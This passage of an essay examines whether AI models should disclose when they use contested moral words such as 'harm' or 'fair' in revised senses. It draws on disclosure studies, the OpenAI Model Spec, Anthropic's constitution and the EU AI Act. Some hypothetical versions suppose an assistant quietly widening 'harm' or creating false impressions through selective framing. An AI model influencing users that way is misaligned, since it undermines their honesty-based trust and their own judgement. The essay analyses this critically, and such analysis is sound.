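The labelled reply lets the user dispute the prediction that the review will distress their friend for an evening, perhaps because she laughs at bad reviews. They can also reject this use of "harm" and say that in their sense of the word the review wouldn't harm her. They can see that the advice to soften the review rests on that distress, and they may think an evening of it is too little to justify the change. The reply gives them no argument for the wide sense of "harm", but they don't need one to decide about the review.

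The argued reply also lets the user question whether people really overlook distress, or ask why the company should decide. But it is about seven times as long as the undeclared one, and most people asking about a review don't want a long discussion of harm. It may also do more to spread the wide sense, since chatbots are most persuasive when they give people information. A developer who wants users to keep their own concept might therefore choose the labelled reply and give the argument only to users who ask.

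### A published policy and a notice in the answer

A company could instead define "harm" once, in a public document, but hardly any users would read it. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

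A published policy is useful to other people, though. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a clear public target helps people tell whether some behaviour "is a bug or a feature". If the company behind an assistant that uses "harm" in the wide sense had published a definition, a journalist could ask the assistant about fifty borderline cases and compare its answers with the definition. A mismatch would suggest that the company had version D. Without a published definition, the journalist could show that the assistant uses the wide sense but not whether anyone meant it to.

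A notice in the answer reaches the user when the word is about to affect a decision. But if an assistant explained "harm" every time it used the word, users would soon skip the explanation, as they skip licence agreements, and miss it in the few cases where it mattered.

The assistant could save its explanation for borderline cases such as the novelist's. The same rule works for "fair". If a bank employee asks whether the lending policy is fair, the assistant should say that everyone who would repay gets a loan and that group B gets half as many loans as group A. The assistant will sometimes misjudge which cases are borderline, perhaps most often in version D, where nobody has noticed that the word has two senses.

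Some important uses of a word also never appear in an answer to the user. If version C's software sorts workplace messages into "harmful" and "harmless" and sends managers a weekly count, the count hides all the borderline cases. The notice has to accompany the count, for example by reporting threats and upsetting remarks separately.

### Labels and announced nudges

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels didn't significantly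 affect how much people changed their minds.

Labels did affect how people judged news headlines. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two studies with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

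These results may be compatible, because readers can assess the arguments in a policy message without knowing who wrote it, but mostly have to trust a headline's source. If that is the explanation, a bare "yes, it would harm her" is more like a headline, and an AI label might make users a little more doubtful of it. But the label would make them equally doubtful when the assistant was warning them about bleach. Neither study tested a label that explained what a word meant.

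The closest experiments on disclosing an influence concern nudges, especially defaults, which are the options people get if they don't choose another. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the medical treatment someone would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default selected. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

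In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave laboratory participants the chance to contribute money towards reducing carbon emissions. Setting a default amount raised contributions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both. None of these announcements significantly changed the default's effect.

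### Weakening an influence and making it acceptable

Whether disclosure weakens an influence is a separate question from whether it makes the influence acceptable, so such studies don't settle whether disclosure works. If you warn someone with hiccups that you are about to startle them, you ruin the cure, yet few people would object to being startled without warning. The father who makes his daughter feel guilty about visiting New York does so openly, but that doesn't excuse him.

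In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) found that consumers judged a default more ethical when the seller disclosed its purpose, but that disclosure didn't reduce its influence on their choices. Asking people to spell out their preferences before choosing did reduce it. A company could therefore win users' approval by announcing what it means by "harm" and still go on changing how they use the word. That could be entirely proper if users understood the announcement and were content with it. If it only reassured them, it would help the company's reputation more than it helped users.

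An influence can still affect people after it is disclosed because they agree with it, because they don't mind either way, or because they can't help it. Someone with no firm view about life support, for example, may sensibly accept the default on the form. Only influence that people can't help gives much cause for concern, and the size of the effect can't distinguish it from the other two kinds. An experiment on "harm" could add a group whose assistant tells them which sense of the word it is using, and later ask them which sense they want to use. If they said they preferred the interest sense but kept sorting cases by the wide one, they would have a habit they didn't want despite the disclosure.

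Such a result is quite possible, since Fischer's experiments suggest that a word's familiar sense stays active even when listeners know the speaker means another. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found something similar in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*. They gave people news reports in which one detail was later retracted, and the retracted detail still affected people's conclusions. A specific warning about this tendency reduced the effect, and adding an alternative explanation reduced it further, but some of it remained.

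The order of the reply may therefore matter. The labelled reply describes the upset evening before calling it harm, so the reader never has to revise a worse first impression. An assistant that began with "Yes, it would harm her" and explained the word two sentences later would be correcting such an impression, and corrections seem to work imperfectly.

Declaring each use also doesn't prevent the effects of repetition. A user who reads a hundred labelled replies has had a hundred chances to refuse the wide sense, but has still practised sorting a hundred cases by it, so their concept may still change. Declaring each use does address much of Kitsik's complaint that reformers don't consult the people whose thinking they shape, provided that refusing is easy and the assistant switches sense when a user asks.

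### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic explains there that by words such as "good" and "ethical" it generally means "whatever these words normally mean". This tells Claude how to read the document. It doesn't directly settle what Claude should mean by "harm" in an answer, although a model that learns to read moral words in their normal sense will probably use them that way too. The normal sense also doesn't settle the borderline cases if English speakers disagree about whether distress is harm.

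Anthropic also gives Claude a rough test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Applied to a company, the test catches version C, whose developer would hate to explain why it widened "harm". It doesn't catch version B, whose developer would happily explain the wide sense to anyone who asked but has never mentioned it. Version D also passes, since nobody can feel uncomfortable about disclosing a habit they haven't noticed. So the test is useful for detecting bad motives but often misses misunderstandings.

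Anthropic's rules on honesty are more relevant here because they also cover false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through true statements or selective framing. An assistant would break these rules if it knew the user would take "harm" as a warning about the friend's career and relied on this. Anthropic also asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones on contested political questions, which would usually rule out calling a disputed lending policy "unfair" without qualification.

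OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five underlying values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require the model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and doubts, while human agency requires it to improve people's ability to understand things and to decide and act for themselves. Revising a word's meaning without saying so fits badly with both values, since users can't choose between two senses of a word if they think it has only one.

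Another of the five values is minimizing harm. Newsroom America summarises it as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Crying for an evening is a foreseeable consequence of receiving a blunt review, but this doesn't settle whether to call it harm.

OpenAI addresses paternalism in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should offer considerations that help people reflect, and should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their actual decision. A developer who thinks users would accept the wide sense of "harm" on reflection, and so uses it without asking, makes the same mistake about a concept.

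The revised Spec keeps objectivity as the default. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI reasoned that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift", and that an explicit instruction keeps any change transparent. This protects users from a model that gradually adopts whatever sense of "harm" pleases them, but not from a sense that was there from the start.

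Much also depends on who runs the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 included a set of "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the revision. One rules out using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation and applies everywhere. Under another, OpenAI promises people insight into the important rules and reasons behind the models' behaviour, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require other companies that build on its models to follow this second principle. Those companies can give the model instructions that users typically don't see, such as "count any distress as harm". If a company did this sincerely, as B's developer does, it is unclear whether it would cross a red line.

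OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Spec, so a good rule wouldn't guarantee a good answer. Examples help show what a rule requires, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Adding a borderline question about harm, with a good and a bad reply, would help. OpenAI has also released test scenarios for checking its models against the Spec, and a set like this could include the novelist's case.

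### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI. For the prohibition to apply, someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it, which is true of any assistant with customers in the EU. The system must also meet conditions concerning its technique, its effect on people's decisions, and the resulting harm.

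The system has to use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. An undeclared revision isn't subliminal in the usual sense, because the user consciously reads the word "harm" and misses only its meaning. Version C's technique is plausibly both manipulative and deceptive, but Version B's is harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people. A developer who knows that users regularly misunderstand "harm" might therefore meet this description without intending to deceive anyone.

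The Commission's guidelines read "purposefully" broadly enough to cover a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or from people's ratings of its answers, without its provider intending this. The word may therefore not exclude version D, though it seems to. Even so, a habit of using "harm" in a broad sense looks more like an unnoticed ambiguity than a technique.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The user who softens the review because of an imagined threat to the friend's career may come close to this. A user whose concept of harm changes over a year, but who makes no particular decision because of it, doesn't, because a changed concept matters under the Article only through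 the decisions it leads to.

Finally, the decision must cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to. A kinder book review doesn't significantly harm anyone, so the ban wouldn't cover the assistant's answer about the novelist. The ban might cover version C at work. If the software labels an employee's messages harmful, and her managers dismiss her because they think this means she injured her colleagues, she loses her income through a decision they might not otherwise have made. A regulator would still have to show that the software's use of "harmful" had appreciably impaired the managers' judgement.

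The Act also uses the word "harm", and its drafters faced the same ambiguity. Psychological harm counts, so the Act doesn't require damage to health or money. But the harm has to be significant, which excludes an evening of crying whichever sense of "harm" a judge uses. The drafters could therefore set a threshold of severity without settling what "harm" covers.

Disclosure isn't an automatic defence, though the Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which it describes as transparent about the system's aims and workings, accurate, and supportive of people's ability to judge for themselves. Version A fits that description well. Article 50 of the Act separately requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but that kind of disclosure helps least with a revised word.

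### Using a different term

An assistant could avoid the whole problem by not revising the word. It could say "distress" or "emotional harm" and leave "harm" alone.

Using a separate term for the revised concept would answer two worries about stretched concepts. *On Public Reason & Inflated Concepts* (Schliesser 2023) discusses John Tasioulas's complaint about "conceptual overreach", in which a concept expands until it absorbs ideas and demands foreign to it. Tasioulas thinks this degrades the ideas citizens need to argue with one another in public. The second worry is whether people who use a revised concept are still discussing what they discussed before, which McPherson and Plunkett (2024) call topic continuity. If someone asks whether offensive speech is harmful and gets an answer about distress, the answer may be true but leave the original question open, and a separate term would make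 it clear that there are two questions.

But the phrase "emotional harm" favors the wide sense of "harm", because most people will assume that emotional harm is a kind of harm. Someone who accepts the phrase as a description of an evening spent crying has partly accepted the wide sense. "Distress" and "upset" don't have this implication, so they have less of the force that reformers wanted from "harm", but an assistant whose job is to inform people doesn't need that force.

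"Fair" is easier to replace because precise substitutes exist, such as "both groups get loans at the same rate" and "everyone who would repay gets a loan", which are hard to confuse. But the bank employee may want to know whether the policy is fair, and would still have to work that out from the two descriptions. An assistant can help by adding the arguments people give for each standard.

### Arguing in words people already share

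Flanigan and Davis object to revising political words even when reformers disclose that they are doing so. They think the practice is usually counterproductive, favours educated people who can follow the latest usage, and treats everyone else as though they didn't understand their own language.

They illustrate this with Betty, who never went to college, and James, who did. When Betty mentions an "illegal immigrant", James tells her that no human is illegal. She doesn't want an argument, so after that she avoids the phrase around him, but she thinks about immigration exactly as she did before. James believes he has persuaded her, and he loses the chance to find out what she thinks. A company could make the same mistake if it saw its users start to write "harm" for distress and concluded that they had adopted the revised concept.

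Flanigan and Davis also cite research in political psychology suggesting that people reject ideas they might otherwise have accepted when they associate those ideas with the other party. If so, declaring a revision may weaken its influence for a bad reason. Users who learn that an assistant counts distress as harm may reject the wide sense because it sounds like something their opponents would say, without considering any argument for it. The developer still shouldn't hide the revision, but if fewer people adopt it after it is declared, that doesn't always mean they have judged better.

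Their alternative has four steps. The speaker finds the contested concept, removes it, replaces it with simpler components whose meaning both sides accept, and then states any moral judgement separately and openly. Applied to the novelist, this might give:

> The review would probably make her cry this evening. I don't expect it to affect her career or her health. I think causing a friend that much distress is a reason to soften the review, though not a decisive one.

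This reply is about as short as the labelled one and doesn't need to define anything. The user can reject the prediction or the moral judgement without learning that philosophers disagree about "harm". The reply spreads no revised sense of the word, and for everyday questions it seems the best of those considered here.

The recipe is harder to follow in politics, as some of Flanigan and Davis's translations show. They translate "love is love" as the view that the government should force religious bakers to cater for gay weddings. Many people who used the slogan wanted same-sex couples to be able to marry and had no particular view about bakers. An opponent's plain paraphrase can misrepresent people as badly as a loaded word does, so the people being paraphrased should get to correct it.

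Institutions also can't always avoid the contested word. A hospital's incident form has a box for harm, and a law against harmful products has to apply to some products and not others. Someone must decide what the word covers in these cases, and plain language can help them argue about that decision but can't replace it.

The most serious objection is that debates in shared words may reflect the injustices of the status quo, as Flanigan and Davis concede. In an example they discuss, legal authorities once understood rape in a way that made it impossible for a husband to rape his wife. Reformers who kept to that shared meaning would have had to agree that no husband had raped his wife.

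Flanigan and Davis reply that reformers could have kept the word's existing meaning and defined a new category of wrong for sexual assault by husbands. They compare this with coverture, the doctrine that kept wives from owning property. Flanigan and Davis point out that reformers ended it without revising "property" or "marriage", by explaining its effects on widows and appealing to husbands' own interests.

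This comparison is less encouraging in light of the dates in England. Parliament gave married women full rights to own property in 1882, but the House of Lords didn't abolish the marital exemption for rape until 1991. The gap shows that ordinary persuasion about one injustice can leave a related one in place for a century, though it doesn't prove that revising the word was what had been missing, since men also had more to lose from the second reform. A separate offence might have carried the same sentence, but it would have implied to wives that what their husbands had done to them wasn't rape.

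Even so, reformers could argue for changing the word in language everybody already shared. They could point out that a husband who forces his wife to have sex when she has refused does the same thing to her as a stranger who forces her, and that marriage doesn't make it any less of a violation. Nobody needs the revised sense of "rape" to understand this or be moved by it. People who accept the argument then have a reason to use one word for both acts, so shared language can lead to a revision as well as serve as an alternative to one.

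The example also counts against an assistant that always uses moral words in their ordinary sense. If a wife in 1950 had asked one whether her husband had raped her, "no" would have been correct by the courts' usage, but a terrible answer to leave her with. A better answer would have told her that the law didn't call it rape, that he had forced her to have sex against her will, and that this was a grave wrong whatever the law called it.
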